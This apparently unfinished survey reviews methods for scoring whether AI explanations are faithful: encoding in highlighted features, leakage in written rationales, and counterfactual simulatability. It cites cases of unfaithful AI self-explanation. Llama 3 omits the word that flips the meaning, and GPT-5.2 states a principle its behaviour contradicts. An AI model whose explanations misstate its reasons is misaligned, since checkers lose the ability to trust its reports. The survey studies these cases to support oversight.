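EVAL-X can score this explanation. It uses only the shown value to assign a probability to the true label, takes the natural logarithm of that probability, and averages over many cases. A perfect score is 0, and guessing between two equally likely labels scores ln 0.5, or about -0.69. Here the shown coin matches the label 90% of the time, and EVAL-X then gives the true label a probability of 0.7. In the other 10% of cases it gives the true label 0.3. The score is therefore

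0.9 × ln 0.7 + 0.1 × ln 0.3 ≈ -0.44.

An explanation that always shows c would be honest, but it scores -0.69 because c alone gives no information about the label. The table compares four explanations, and its last two columns give the amount of information in the selection and a score called STRIPE-X, which subtracts a penalty for that information.

| What the explanation shows | EVAL-X | Information in the selection (nats) | STRIPE-X |
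|---|---|---|---|
| c, and whichever of a or b matters | -0.33 | 0 | -0.33 |
| Whichever of a or b matters, without c | -0.44 | 0.10 | -2.48 |
| Always a | -0.61 | 0 | -0.61 |
| Always c | -0.69 | 0 | -0.69 |

The best explanation shows two coins and leaves out nothing relevant. But if the explanation can show only one coin, EVAL-X gives its highest score to an explanation that encodes the prediction.

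EVAL-X's ranking suits someone who only wants to guess the label, because the relevant coin helps more than c, which is useless alone. But someone who wants to know what the label depends on will wrongly conclude that c does not matter. A checker usually needs to know what the system relied on, so the ranking should be reversed for that purpose.

### Which scores catch encoding?

Puli and colleagues call a score a weak detector if no explanation with the best possible score encodes. They call a score a strong detector if every explanation that does not encode scores higher than every explanation that does.

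ROAR, a method that Hooker and colleagues introduced in 2019, is neither. As Puli and colleagues describe it, ROAR hides the highlighted features and tests how well a predictor can do with the rest. Poor performance is taken as evidence that the highlighted features were important. In the coin example, hiding the relevant coin leaves c and the irrelevant coin, which together provide no information about the label, so the encoding explanation gets the best possible score.

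Puli and colleagues analyse another method, FRESH, in the same way and reach the same conclusion. But *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020), which introduced FRESH, describes a different procedure from the one they analyse. It trains a predictor on the highlighted text alone and treats the highlights as faithful because the predictor had no other input. This procedure also fails on the coins, because a predictor trained on the shown coins will learn that they match the label 90% of the time, the best accuracy possible even with all three coins.

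EVAL-X is a weak detector, meaning that an explanation that encodes cannot reach the best possible score. An explanation reaches that score only if its shown values predict the label as well as the whole input does, so the selection can add no further information about the label. But people usually want short highlights, and a limit on length can rule out every explanation that would reach the best score. The highest-scoring explanation within the limit may then encode, as it does when only one coin can be shown.

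REAL-X can also produce encoding explanations. When Puli and colleagues limited it to one feature in a simulation similar to the coin example, it made the same choices as the encoding explanation on at least 80% of inputs. When they limited it to one quarter of the picture in an image task, it did so on all inputs. Ellinson and colleagues list REAL-X as a method that avoids leakage, and in their tests, which set no such limit, it always showed the switch. The two findings are compatible because the REAL-X predictor cannot learn a code, but the selector still receives the whole input and can choose features based on parts of the input it does not show.

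If EVAL-X reports accuracy instead of log probability, it is no longer even a weak detector. In the coin example, guessing that the label matches the shown value is right 90% of the time, the same as with the whole input. Accuracy exposed the single-pixel code only because the pixel's value was useless for predicting the label.

Puli and colleagues' STRIPE-X score is the EVAL-X score minus a penalty. The penalty is a fixed weight times the conditional mutual information between the selection and the label, which measures how much the selection helps predict the label once the shown values are known. The mutual information is zero if the explanation does not encode and positive if it does. For the encoding explanation in the coin example, it is about 0.10 nats. With the weight of 20 that Puli and colleagues used in their experiments, the score drops from -0.44 to -2.48.

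An explanation that does not encode receives no penalty, and it never scores below what guessing from the label frequencies would score. This floor is -0.69 for two equally common labels, and any explanation that scores below it must encode. If the penalty has a large enough weight, every encoding explanation falls below the floor, which makes STRIPE-X a strong detector.

But the weight needed depends on the explanation. In the coin example, any weight above about 2.5 is enough. With two equally common labels and a weight of 20, encoding of more than about 0.035 nats always pushes the score below the floor, but smaller amounts may go undetected.

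Puli and colleagues tested this on images composed of cat and dog photographs, where a coloured patch determined which of two photographs supplied the label. An explanation that always showed the same photograph, and so did not encode, scored -0.61 on both EVAL-X and STRIPE-X. An explanation that showed the relevant photograph but hid the colour scored better on EVAL-X, at -0.41, but worse on STRIPE-X, at -0.87. An explanation that encoded by position scored -5.95.

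In practice, both scores depend on trained models that may be wrong. Puli and colleagues imagine an evaluator that has mistakenly learned to answer 1 when given one meaningless feature and 0 when given another. An explanation could get a perfect EVAL-X score just by choosing which of these features to highlight. With STRIPE-X, a large weight on the penalty also magnifies any error in estimating it, so an explanation that doesn't encode the prediction could fail the test.

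### Asking a language model for the words that mattered

Puli and colleagues also used STRIPE-X to test highlights chosen by Meta's language model Llama 3. They generated 10,000 short reviews that described the writer's day with one adjective and the film with another. Each review ended with either "that is it" or "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". With the second ending, the adjective first used for the day applies to the film, and vice versa. They prompted the model to classify the review of the film as positive or negative and to select the words behind its decision.

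The model's highlights scored -2.78, far below the floor of -0.69. The EVAL-X part of the score was a reasonable -0.50, and the penalty made up the rest. In more than 70% of cases, the model selected the adjective that described the film but left out the sentence that determined which adjective did. One review called the day "resplendent" and the film "hollow". The model selected only "hollow" when the review ended normally and only "resplendent" when it ended with the reversal.

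The prompt told the model to include all the words it had looked at, but also to select as few words as possible, which may have encouraged it to leave out the switch. The test shows that asking for a complete list is not always enough. Puli and colleagues built a switch into every review, so the test does not measure how common the problem is in ordinary text.

The harm also depends on what else the checker reads. Anyone who reads a full two-sentence review will notice the reversal. In a long contract, the clause that changes the meaning of a highlighted sentence might be forty pages away, and the checker may be using the highlights to avoid reading those pages.

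### Choosing features without looking ahead

Highlighted evidence can encode a prediction because the selector's choice of what to show can depend on features it hides. Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, prevent this by removing that dependence. They prove that a selector leaks nothing if and only if the probability of each selection depends solely on the values shown in that selection, so that changing a hidden feature never changes the probability.

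Oosterhuis and colleagues' definition is stricter than Puli and colleagues'. Suppose a selector chooses between two features by a hidden coin flip unrelated to the label. Puli and colleagues would not count this as encoding, because the choice gives no information about the label, but Oosterhuis and colleagues would count it as a leak because the choice reveals how the coin landed.

Their method, sequential unmasking without reversion (SUWR), meets the stricter condition by revealing features in steps:

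1. Every feature starts out hidden.
2. The selector reveals one or more features without having seen any values, so it follows the same rule for every input.
3. It looks at the revealed values and either stops or reveals more.
4. It can never hide a feature again, and the predictor uses only what is visible at the end.

With the three coins, SUWR can reveal c first and then a or b, depending on what c shows. The explanation then contains both coins that matter and scores -0.33. But if SUWR can show only one coin, it has to choose which one before seeing any of them, and its best possible score is -0.61. The encoding explanation scored -0.44, so the guarantee lowers the score when highlights must be very short. Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that this loss is unavoidable whenever the features can occur in any combination.

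They also used this kind of limit to look for leaks in other methods. They designed a task with ten binary features and calculated the best accuracy possible without leaking for each number of features shown. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet all exceeded this limit. TabNet predicted the label perfectly from two features, although the label depends on all ten. SUWR came close to the limit without exceeding it.

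The guarantee did not make SUWR less accurate on new data. On six standard simulated tasks, it predicted at least as well as the four other methods, and on the three tasks with a switch it always highlighted the switch. With images of clothing, it correctly identified a pair of trousers from two patches of nine pixels each. However, a person might not always see why a highlighted patch matters. For example, SUWR recognised a bag partly from an empty patch above it.

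SUWR can be slow when an input has many features, because the selector has to run again at every step. It also works only for a system that makes its prediction from the revealed features. Its guarantee doesn't cover a language model that reads a whole document and then picks out a few sentences, because the model's choice can depend on everything it read.

All of these methods compare the features that an explanation shows with those it hides. A written explanation does not divide the input this way, so Puli and colleagues' definition does not apply to it. In their example, a question asks who won a skiing event three years after her debut in 2021. Highlights could mark the words "3 years after her debut in 2021", but they could not show the step of calculating that the year was 2024. A written rationale could include that step, but its wording could also give away the answer. Puli and colleagues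 leave detecting this to future work.

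## How can one measure what a written rationale adds beyond the answer?

Researchers compare how well a reader predicts the answer with and without the rationale, since STRIPE-X cannot score a written rationale. The reader is usually a trained model, because the comparison takes thousands of predictions.

The raw gain is a poor measure because naming the answer helps a reader at least as much as giving a reason for it. Three scores are designed to correct for this. Leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) groups rationales by whether they give the answer away. REV compares each rationale with a sentence that only restates the question and answer. RORA trains the reader to ignore the words that give the answer away. The main tests of all three date from 2020 to 2024 and used rationales from people and older models, the best of which was GPT-4. These tests provide evidence about the scores but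 hardly any about the rationales of current models.

### Adjusting for leakage

To calculate LAS, Hase and colleagues train a language model, the simulator, to predict another model's answers. For each question, the simulator makes one prediction from the question and the rationale together, one from the question alone and one from the rationale alone. The calculation has three steps:

1. Subtract the question-only result from the result with both, counting a right prediction as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The difference is 1 if the rationale corrected the simulator, -1 if it misled the simulator and 0 if it changed nothing. This removes credit for answers that the simulator could guess from the question.
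2. Put the rationale in the leaking group if the simulator predicted the answer from the rationale alone, and in the non-leaking group if it did not.
3. Average the differences within each group, then take the mean of the two averages, however unequal the groups are in size.

In symbols, let x be the question, e the rationale and ŷ the model's answer, and let 1[ŷ | x, e] equal 1 when the simulator predicts ŷ from x and e. Then

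LAS = ½ (LAS₁ + LAS₀),

where LAS₁ is the average of 1[ŷ | x, e] − 1[ŷ | x] over the leaking rationales and LAS₀ is the same average over the others. Since ŷ is whatever the model answered, a rationale for a wrong answer can score as well as one for a right answer.

Suppose that 850 of 1,000 rationales leak and raise the simulator's accuracy by 5 points, while the other 150 lower it by 20 points. The plain average is

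(850 × 5 − 150 × 20) / 1,000 = +1.25 points,

so the rationales look slightly helpful. The adjusted score is (5 − 20) / 2 = -7.5, because the rationales misled the simulator whenever it could not read the answer off them.

Equal weighting gives a few rationales a lot of influence. In this example, each non-leaking rationale counts almost six times as much as each leaking one. For the human rationales for sentence pairs, 97% of which leak, it would count about 32 times as much, so the score can have a wide margin of error.

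### What the adjustment changed

Hase and colleagues compared human rationales with those of four systems built on T5, a language model from 2019. Some systems wrote the rationale from the question alone, and others wrote it to support a given answer.

| Source of the rationales | Simulator accuracy, commonsense questions | LAS | Simulator accuracy, sentence pairs | LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90.1% | 14.7 | 98.4% | 4.3 |
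| One model, explaining a given answer | 92.3% | -1.3 | 99.97% | 4.3 |
| One model, explaining from the question alone | 81.1% | -7.1 | 93.7% | -15.8 |
| Separate models, with a rationale for every option | 88.5% | 10.3 | 99.8% | 6.7 |
| Separate models, explaining from the question alone | 82.2% | 3.8 | 93.9% | 0.6 |

On the commonsense questions, the simulator was more accurate with one model's rationales (92.3%) than with human ones (90.1%). But the model's rationales had an adjusted score of -1.3, compared with 14.7 for the human ones, so judging by accuracy alone would have favored the wrong set.

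That gap persisted when Hase and colleagues repeated the training with different random seeds. Over three runs, the model scored between -1.3 and 6.3, and the human rationales between 14.7 and 16.2. The choice of simulator mattered more. On sentence pairs, replacing T5 with RoBERTa-Large changed the human rationales' score from 4.3 to -1.1. A LAS score therefore describes how a set of rationales affects one particular simulator.

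Three of the researchers played the simulator for 600 rationales to see whether a model can stand in for a person. They agreed with the model 468 times (78%) about whether a rationale leaked the answer, and most disagreements were leaks the model had missed. They agreed less about whether a rationale had helped, with a rank correlation of 0.29, against 0.53 for leakage. Of the 159 rationales that had corrected the model, only 50 also corrected the person. Most of the others made no difference to the person, often because people could already guess the answer from the question.

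Crowdworkers rated leaking rationales higher, even though the instructions told them to give low marks to explanations that only repeated the answer. Their ratings also did not track LAS, so they cannot substitute for it. Among leaking rationales for commonsense questions, those that corrected the simulator averaged 2.58 out of 5, and those that made no difference averaged 2.65.

A more serious problem with LAS is that the leaking group still supplies half the score. Suppose a system restates its answer in 850 rationales, raising accuracy on those cases by 30 points, and gives filler that doesn't affect accuracy in the other 150. It would score (30 + 0) / 2 = 15, slightly above the human rationales. The rationale-quality score (RQ), which Wiegreffe and colleagues introduced in 2020, offers even less protection against leakage. It measures the same gain in accuracy, but for the correct answer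 instead of the model's answer, and it does not group rationales by leakage.

### Subtracting a restatement

REV measures what a rationale adds to a vacuous one, such as the sentence about keeping mushrooms in the refrigerator. Chen and colleagues train two evaluators to name the answer. One reads only the vacuous sentence b, and the other reads b together with the rationale r. For an answer y,

REV = log g(y | r, b) − log g′(y | b),

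where g and g′ are the probabilities the two evaluators give to y. Suppose the evaluator that reads only the vacuous sentence gives "refrigerator" a probability of 0.5. If adding a rationale about cold slowing decay raises this to 0.8, the score is ln (0.8 / 0.5), or about 0.47. A second restatement would leave it at 0.5 and score 0. A rationale that supported a different answer might lower it to 0.2 and score -0.92.

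An evaluator can be unsure of an answer even when the sentence it reads contains that answer. It is not given the question, so it has to work out which words are the answer.

Chen and colleagues tested REV on four datasets. On ECQA, a set of commonsense questions, human rationales scored 0.79, and rationales that a T5 model wrote for the correct answer scored 0.78. When the model had to choose the answer itself, its rationales scored 0.58 if it answered first and 0.56 if it explained first. People who judged 230 of the questions ranked the four kinds of rationale in the same order. LAS and RQ reversed the last two, though the REV scores for those two were very close. The vacuous sentences scored high on LAS and RQ but necessarily scored low on REV, which uses them as its baseline.

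REV also scores single rationales more finely than LAS and RQ do. For 250 rationales by GPT-3, Chen and colleagues compared the three scores with people's judgements of whether each rationale supported its answer. A positive REV score matched those judgements 80% of the time. LAS indicated support for only 35% of the rationales and RQ for 23%, mainly because both scores are zero when the rationale does not change whether the simulator is right, which happened in more than half of the cases.

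However, a high REV score does not indicate that the answer is right. On commonsense questions, GPT-3 got 77% of the answers right and its reasoning had an average score of 0.92. LaMDA, a Google model, got only 59% right, but its reasoning averaged 0.99. For both models, the scores were distributed similarly for right and wrong answers. REV also does not check facts, so a checker who used it to decide which answers to accept would catch few errors.

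Its baseline also causes trouble when the possible answers are fixed, as with yes-or-no questions. "Chuck Norris could ride a horse" gives away a "yes" by its form alone, so the evaluator is almost certain of the answer before it reads any rationale, and even an excellent reason can add almost nothing. Jiang and colleagues raise this objection, which may help explain why human rationales for sentence pairs scored only 0.08. Chen and colleagues attribute that low score to the rationales themselves, many of which follow a template such as "A implies B", and the two explanations could both be true.

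Jiang and colleagues found a different flaw on questions with open answers. Repeating the question earned a REV score of 0.436, while human rationales for ECQA scored 0.284 with the evaluators they trained. The repeated question probably helps the evaluator find the answer in the vacuous sentence.

### Making the reader ignore the leak

Jiang and colleagues designed RORA to measure what the rest of a rationale contributes once the leak no longer helps. This takes several models:

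1. A weak classifier learns to predict the answer from the rationale alone. The researchers calculate how much each word contributes to its predictions across the whole dataset and flag the words above a threshold. They assume that a weak classifier will notice giveaway phrases but cannot follow an argument.
2. Another model rewrites the flagged words once for each possible answer. "The answer is True" becomes "The answer is False" in one copy, while the label attached to the question remains "True" in both. Words that do not depend on the answer mostly stay as they were.
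3. An evaluator learns to predict the label from all the copies, with a penalty for relying on anything that works in one copy and fails in another. A second evaluator learns from the questions alone.

The score compares the two evaluators on the original rationales:

RORA = average of [log p(y | x, r) − log p₀(y | x)],

where p comes from the evaluator that reads the rationale and p₀ from the one that reads only the question.

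Deleting the flagged words would be simpler but can create new clues. In English, for example, a gap before the main verb often means the missing word was "not", and models in pilot experiments learned to use such patterns. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) reports the same problem in medical case texts, where replacing the names of diagnoses with a placeholder gave classifiers a new clue.

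The main comparison used StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts.

| Rationale | LAS | RQ | REV | RORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written facts | 0.024 | 0.138 | -0.038 | 0.115 |
| The same facts and "The answer is True" | undefined | 0.406 | 0.145 | 0.119 |
| Question and answer joined in one sentence | 0.131 | 0.376 | -0.005 | 0.043 |
| "The answer is True" alone | undefined | 0.406 | 0.147 | 0.038 |

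(The columns use different scales, so only comparisons within a column mean anything.)

Only RORA scores both versions of the facts about equally and well above the restatements. LAS is undefined in two rows because every rationale leaks, so the non-leaking group is empty. REV scores the bare answer, "The answer is True", highest. RORA still gives the bare answer about a third of the score of the human-written facts, so the leak still has some effect on the evaluator. With a stronger evaluator, DeBERTa, the facts scored 0.381 and the bare answer 0.024. With the original evaluator but without RORA's three steps, the bare answer scored 0.673.

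On ECQA, where the answers are open, REV also ranked the human rationales far above the restatements, whereas LAS gave its highest score to the bare answer.

Jiang and colleagues also collected human ratings of rationales by GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Flan-T5 for 229 of the StrategyQA questions. RORA's scores had a correlation of 0.36 with these ratings, compared with 0.05 for REV's. RORA also ranked the four models in the same order as people did, but so did RQ, which has no protection against leakage, so the ranking is weak evidence for RORA's extra steps. The correlation of 0.36 is modest, and RORA's score depends on settings that someone has to choose. If the penalty in the third step is too small, the leak still raises the score, and if it is too large, every rationale scores close to zero.

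### Testing the scores

REV and RORA each do best in the paper that introduced them, on tests that target the weakness they were meant to fix. Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *FRAME*, looked for more general requirements and proposed three axioms:

- The highest score should go to the model's predicted answer, used as its own rationale.
- Rewording that rationale should hardly change its score, but changing its meaning should change the score a lot.
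- The score of that rationale should stay about the same whether the model is accurate or inaccurate, and whether the particular answer is right or wrong.

The requirement about the highest score does the opposite of controlling for leakage, because it makes "C" the best possible explanation of the answer C. Chan and colleagues chose it to test whether a score measures consistency between rationale and answer, and no rationale is more consistent with an answer than the answer itself. They accept that such a rationale reveals very little about how the model reasoned.

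They tested four ways of measuring simulatability, and none was best on all three axioms. A model serving as its own simulator predicted its answers perfectly from the question alone, so no rationale could earn a positive score. Simulators trained on correct answers, as in RQ, responded best to changes in meaning. But on sentence pairs, adding the predicted answer did not reliably help them, and their scores varied with the model's accuracy.

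Simulators trained on the model's own answers, as in LAS, responded weakly to changes in a rationale's meaning. On sentence pairs, these changes moved their score by about 5 points, compared with 41 for the RQ type. Scores for the predicted answer also differed by 33 points depending on whether it was right or wrong.

Chan and colleagues blame prior knowledge, because a simulator that can already do the task needs the rationale less. Their version uses simulators with no earlier training. It did best on the first and third axioms, but on the commonsense questions it responded much less to changes in meaning than the RQ type did.

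A version with human simulators hid the meaning of the text by shifting each letter one place, so that "hello" became "ifmmp". Five people worked through 50 questions. The predicted answer raised their accuracy by 72 points with the scrambled text and by 52 with ordinary text. The difference shows how much a reader's own knowledge can affect the measurement, though few checkers will read scrambled explanations in practice.

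FRAME did not test the feature that distinguishes LAS, which is grouping examples by whether the rationale leaks the answer. With that grouping, LAS would be undefined for the rationale in the first axiom, because that rationale is the answer itself and always leaks. Chan and colleagues recommend that research move beyond scores based on consistency between rationale and answer.

Prior knowledge is still a problem with newer simulators. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, gave language models explanations of a classifier's past decisions and asked them to predict its decisions on new texts. The classifier was wrong on half of these texts, so a simulator that always gave the correct label would score 50%. Simulators that saw only the task description and the class names scored over 70% on several datasets, so on those datasets they must have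 made at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes themselves. Explanations added little for three of the four simulators, and the fourth did worse with them.

One remedy is to replace the class names with labels such as "Class_0", so that the simulator has to learn their meaning from the explanations. Poché and colleagues showed that this rewards explanations that leak the answer. They constructed an explanation that only names the predicted class. From it, the simulator can learn that "Class_0" means "surgeon" and then do the task by itself. This explanation beat every other concept-based method they tested. They recommend including such a baseline in any test with anonymous labels, and choosing more cases where the classifier is wrong.

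### When a reason settles the answer

A test that scores a rationale only by how well an ideal reader can predict the answer from it cannot distinguish conclusive reasons from a bare statement of the answer, even when the test is run perfectly. Suppose the two answers to a true-or-false question are equally likely beforehand. The reader's uncertainty is then ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. "The answer is True" reduces it to zero, and so does a complete proof for anyone who can follow it. Both therefore provide 0.69 nats of information about the answer and receive the same score.

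In practice, scores can distinguish a statement from its proof only because real readers have limits. REV and RORA rely on a theory of "usable" information, which counts only what a given family of models can extract. A weak reader may understand the statement but miss the proof, and this difference disappears as readers improve.

Two of Hase and colleagues' examples show how LAS scores rationales that leak the answer. In the first, the task was to compare a sentence about a running girl with the claim "A boy runs into a wall", and the rationale was "A girl is not a boy." This rationale gives a reason and names no label, but it counted as leaking because both the model and the human simulator could tell the answer from it. It scored 0. In the second, a man of the cloth puts a black substance on someone's forehead, and the claim is that the men are at church. The correct label is "neutral",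 meaning that the claim may or may not be true. The rationale, "You can not infer they are at church", only rewords the label. It also counted as leaking, but it scored 1.

The density argument for the glass marble would have the same problem. A simulator that can compare four numbers will predict "glass marble" from the argument alone, so LAS will group the argument with the restatement. As simulators improve, fewer rationales remain in the non-leaking group, until the score becomes unstable or undefined.

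RORA relies on its first classifier being too weak to follow reasons, but some reasons are very short. A classifier that looks only at words could easily learn that "not" goes with contradiction, and RORA might then edit out the point of "A girl is not a boy". It could also miss a leak that takes some understanding to detect, such as the hint that the answer is a toy children roll along the floor. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that RORA can only approximately separate leaks from reasons.

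Some recent work uses a narrower test that checks only for an explicit statement of the answer. For competition mathematics, *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) searches a reasoning trace for the correct answer as a standalone number. For other tasks, it uses a language model to look for a complete statement of the answer, and the model's results matched a manual check of 50 examples from each dataset. The judge in *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) also flags any expression mathematically equal to the answer but allows methods and partial set-ups. Such tests would rightly pass the density argument but would probably also pass the hint about the toy. A search for a number can also flag an intermediate result that happens to equal the answer.

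Medical case texts suggest that a search for explicit answers can miss much of the information that points to them. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* found that texts written after the diagnosis was known gave more clues to it than the information available when the patient arrived. Filtering out diagnosis names left most of this extra signal in place. Some of it may come from ordinary medical history that a doctor could have taken at the bedside, which the study could not separate from hindsight.

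### Recent scores with little protection

Several newer measures do not control for leakage, and some reward it. *Chart-RVR* (2025) scores a model's reasoning about charts by how much it raises a larger model's log probability for the correct answer. This is essentially RORA without its three steps, the version that gave "The answer is True" a score of 0.673. *From "Thinking" to "Justifying"* (2026) rewards stating the answer near both the beginning and the end of an explanation. This suits its purpose of making explanations easy for experts to review, but its scores are not evidence that an explanation contains reasons.

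Bailleux, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Quality Assessment as Ranking with Listwise Rewards*, train models to rank explanations, then use the rankings as a reward when training other models to write explanations. In their example about a musician playing guitar on stage, a real reason scores 0.91, the empty restatement "The premise supports the hypothesis" scores 0.52, and an explanation for the wrong label scores 0.32. Whether scoring a restatement above an attempt that supports the wrong answer pushes models towards restatements would depend on how often they can find a real reason.

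*Believing without Seeing* (2025) comes closer to REV. It uses GPT-4o to list whatever a rationale contains beyond the hypothesis it supports, and counts the rationale as informative if the list is not empty. A single irrelevant fact would pass this test, although a separate score checks the rationale against the image.

Length may also affect these measures. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) found a correlation of 0.895 across seven datasets between the average length of the rationales and the usable information in them. Two datasets with extreme values probably account for much of that correlation, since the other five all scored within 0.005 of zero on usable information.

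Hong and Roth (2026) take another approach in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*. They tell the reader the answer from the start and test the reader's predictions on a different question, so a rationale gains nothing by repeating the answer.

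## Does an explanation help predict what the model does on other inputs?

Counterfactual simulatability is how well an explanation of one output helps an observer predict the model's outputs on changed inputs. To measure it, researchers show a predictor, either a person or a model, a question and the answer a model gave. The predictor then guesses how that model will answer a changed version of the question, once without the model's explanation and once with it. The predictor knows the original answer both times, so an explanation that only repeats that answer cannot help.

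### From a changed question to a score

In the marble question, all four explanations scored the same on the original input. But when "an ice cube" becomes "an ice cube straight from the freezer", the system switches its answer to the ice, and only the word-count explanation leads a predictor to expect that.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) introduced this test for free-form written explanations. In one of its examples, GPT-4 said that a BLT was hard to get in Casablanca because it contains bacon and Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people seldom eat pork. This sensible explanation would lead a reader to expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 said the opposite.

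Their main score, precision, is the share of changed questions on which the answer implied by the explanation matches the model's actual answer. It covers only questions to which the explanation implies an answer, and people do not always agree on which ones those are. One explanation was that a monkey would not outlive a human, because monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80. Some annotators thought this also implied an answer to whether turtles can outlive sharks, since the model evidently compares lifespans, while others thought it did not, since the explanation gives no lifespan for either animal.

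Chen and colleagues found a precision of about 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on tasks with two possible answers, where guessing would give 50%. Explanations that people found more plausible were not more precise. When the researchers made a model justify the answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the score does detect misleading explanations.

But precision has no comparison without the explanation, and a predictor might have guessed just as well from the original answer alone. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, add that comparison in their normalised simulatability gain:

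NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀),

where A₀ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and A₁ its accuracy with it. Suppose a predictor gets six of ten changed questions right without the explanation and eight right with it. The NSG is (0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.5, or 50%, because the explanation removed half of the errors. A negative score means that the explanation made the predictions worse. If the same explanation implied an answer to only five of the ten questions, and four of those answers matched, its precision would be 80%.

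### Explanations from the model and from its rivals

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5, Gemini 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families. They turned seven public datasets into short written cases, each with a two-answer question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will soon resign, or which of two groups a car should hit. They used 7,000 pairs of cases. Both cases in a pair came from the same dataset and, outside the moral dilemmas, differed in at most two features. Five small or mid-sized models predicted the tested models' answers.

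Explanations improved the predictions for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points (an NSG of 11% to 37%). For Claude Sonnet 4.5, prediction accuracy rose from 72.5% to 81.8%, so the explanations removed about a third of the errors. No explanation could have removed them all, because models do not always give the same answer twice. For Qwen3-32B, the explanations reached an NSG of 35.6%, while a predictor that knew the model's most common answer to every question would have reached 77.8%.

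Some explanations were badly wrong. In about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors guessed wrong after reading the explanation, though in some of these they might have guessed wrong without it too. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men instead of swerving and killing four women. It explained that it avoids active intervention when the numbers are equal. But when the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved and killed the four men.

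An explanation could help just by telling the predictor which features matter for heart disease in general. If so, another model's explanation should work just as well. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. The table shows the results of swapping explanations between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

| Model to predict | NSG with its own explanation | NSG with the other model's | Share of the gain that remained |
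|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | 33.9% | 30.5% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, high reasoning | 39.8% | 33.4% | 84% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 31.6% | 22.7% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 36.4% | 30.7% | 84% |

GPT-5.2 has no access to Claude's internals, yet when Claude ran without reasoning, GPT-5.2's explanations improved predictions of Claude's behavior nine tenths as much as Claude's own explanations did. Most of the gain therefore requires no self-knowledge. The remaining 3.4 points are statistically reliable, and Mayne and colleagues found that self-explanations had an average advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 points in all five model families. They take this as evidence that models have some privileged access to their own reasons.

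Neither part of the gain is easy to interpret. Two models that give the same answer may have the same reasons, in which case GPT-5.2's explanation is also true of Claude. And a model could get the extra 3.4 points without observing its own processing. For example, if it generally gives weight to how long an employee has been in a job, it will tend both to mention that in explanations and to act on it.

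One pair of explanations shows where the advantage comes from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 stressed the short time in the job, while Claude mentioned low pay, a junior post, age and education. When the case was changed so that the employee had been there longer and had more education, the two models gave different answers. All five predictors were right when given the model's own explanation and wrong when given the other model's.

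### Traces, rationales and highlighted sentences

To compare explanation types, Hong and Roth had three small models answer questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5 mini then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage, for 1,204 pairs of questions. Some explanations were the models' own reasoning traces or after-the-fact rationales. Others were verbalised attributions, for which a program altered parts of the passage to find which most affected the answer, and a template put the most influential part into a sentence. The table gives the gain in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points.

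| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Influential sentence and words | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| After-the-fact rationale | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential word or phrase | -0.3 | -1.1 | 0.6 |

The attributions were almost useless after being fluently rewritten, and a plain template that quoted the right sentence did far better than a rationale in the model's own words. Reasoning traces helped most, but some of that help looks like a new kind of leakage. In one example, the trace notes that the passage does not mention an Office of Eastern Medicine, and the changed question asks when that office was founded. The trace therefore also came close to answering the changed question, and with it GPT-5 mini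 correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer.

Changing the question limits leakage less when both questions draw on the same few facts. Llama's traces raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy by 24.0 points when it was predicting Llama and by 18.2 points on average when it was predicting the other two models, so about three quarters of the benefit was not specific to Llama.

### When people make the predictions

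The gains for people have been much smaller. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to altered versions of yes-or-no questions, first without its explanation and then with it. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct guesses in 700, which could easily be chance. Confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Seeing each question a second time may explain some of the increase in confidence, but the volunteers felt much surer than their accuracy justified.

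The volunteers' comments suggest that an explanation helped when it stated a criterion they could apply to the new question, such as the existence of a programme that provides free school lunches. It did not help when the new question changed a condition the explanation did not mention. Sometimes a persuasive detail led people to abandon a correct guess. One person read an explanation comparing mail carriers with more dangerous jobs and concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

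Language models gained far more from the explanations than people did, about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. These models could decline to guess, so they may have gained partly by answering more often. On the questions people also answered, the model's guesses matched theirs only about 60% of the time, and chance agreement on yes-or-no questions would be around 50%. Chen and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but on a more tightly defined task. Scores from model predictors are therefore weak evidence of how human checkers would do.

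### Unexpected behaviour in real conversations

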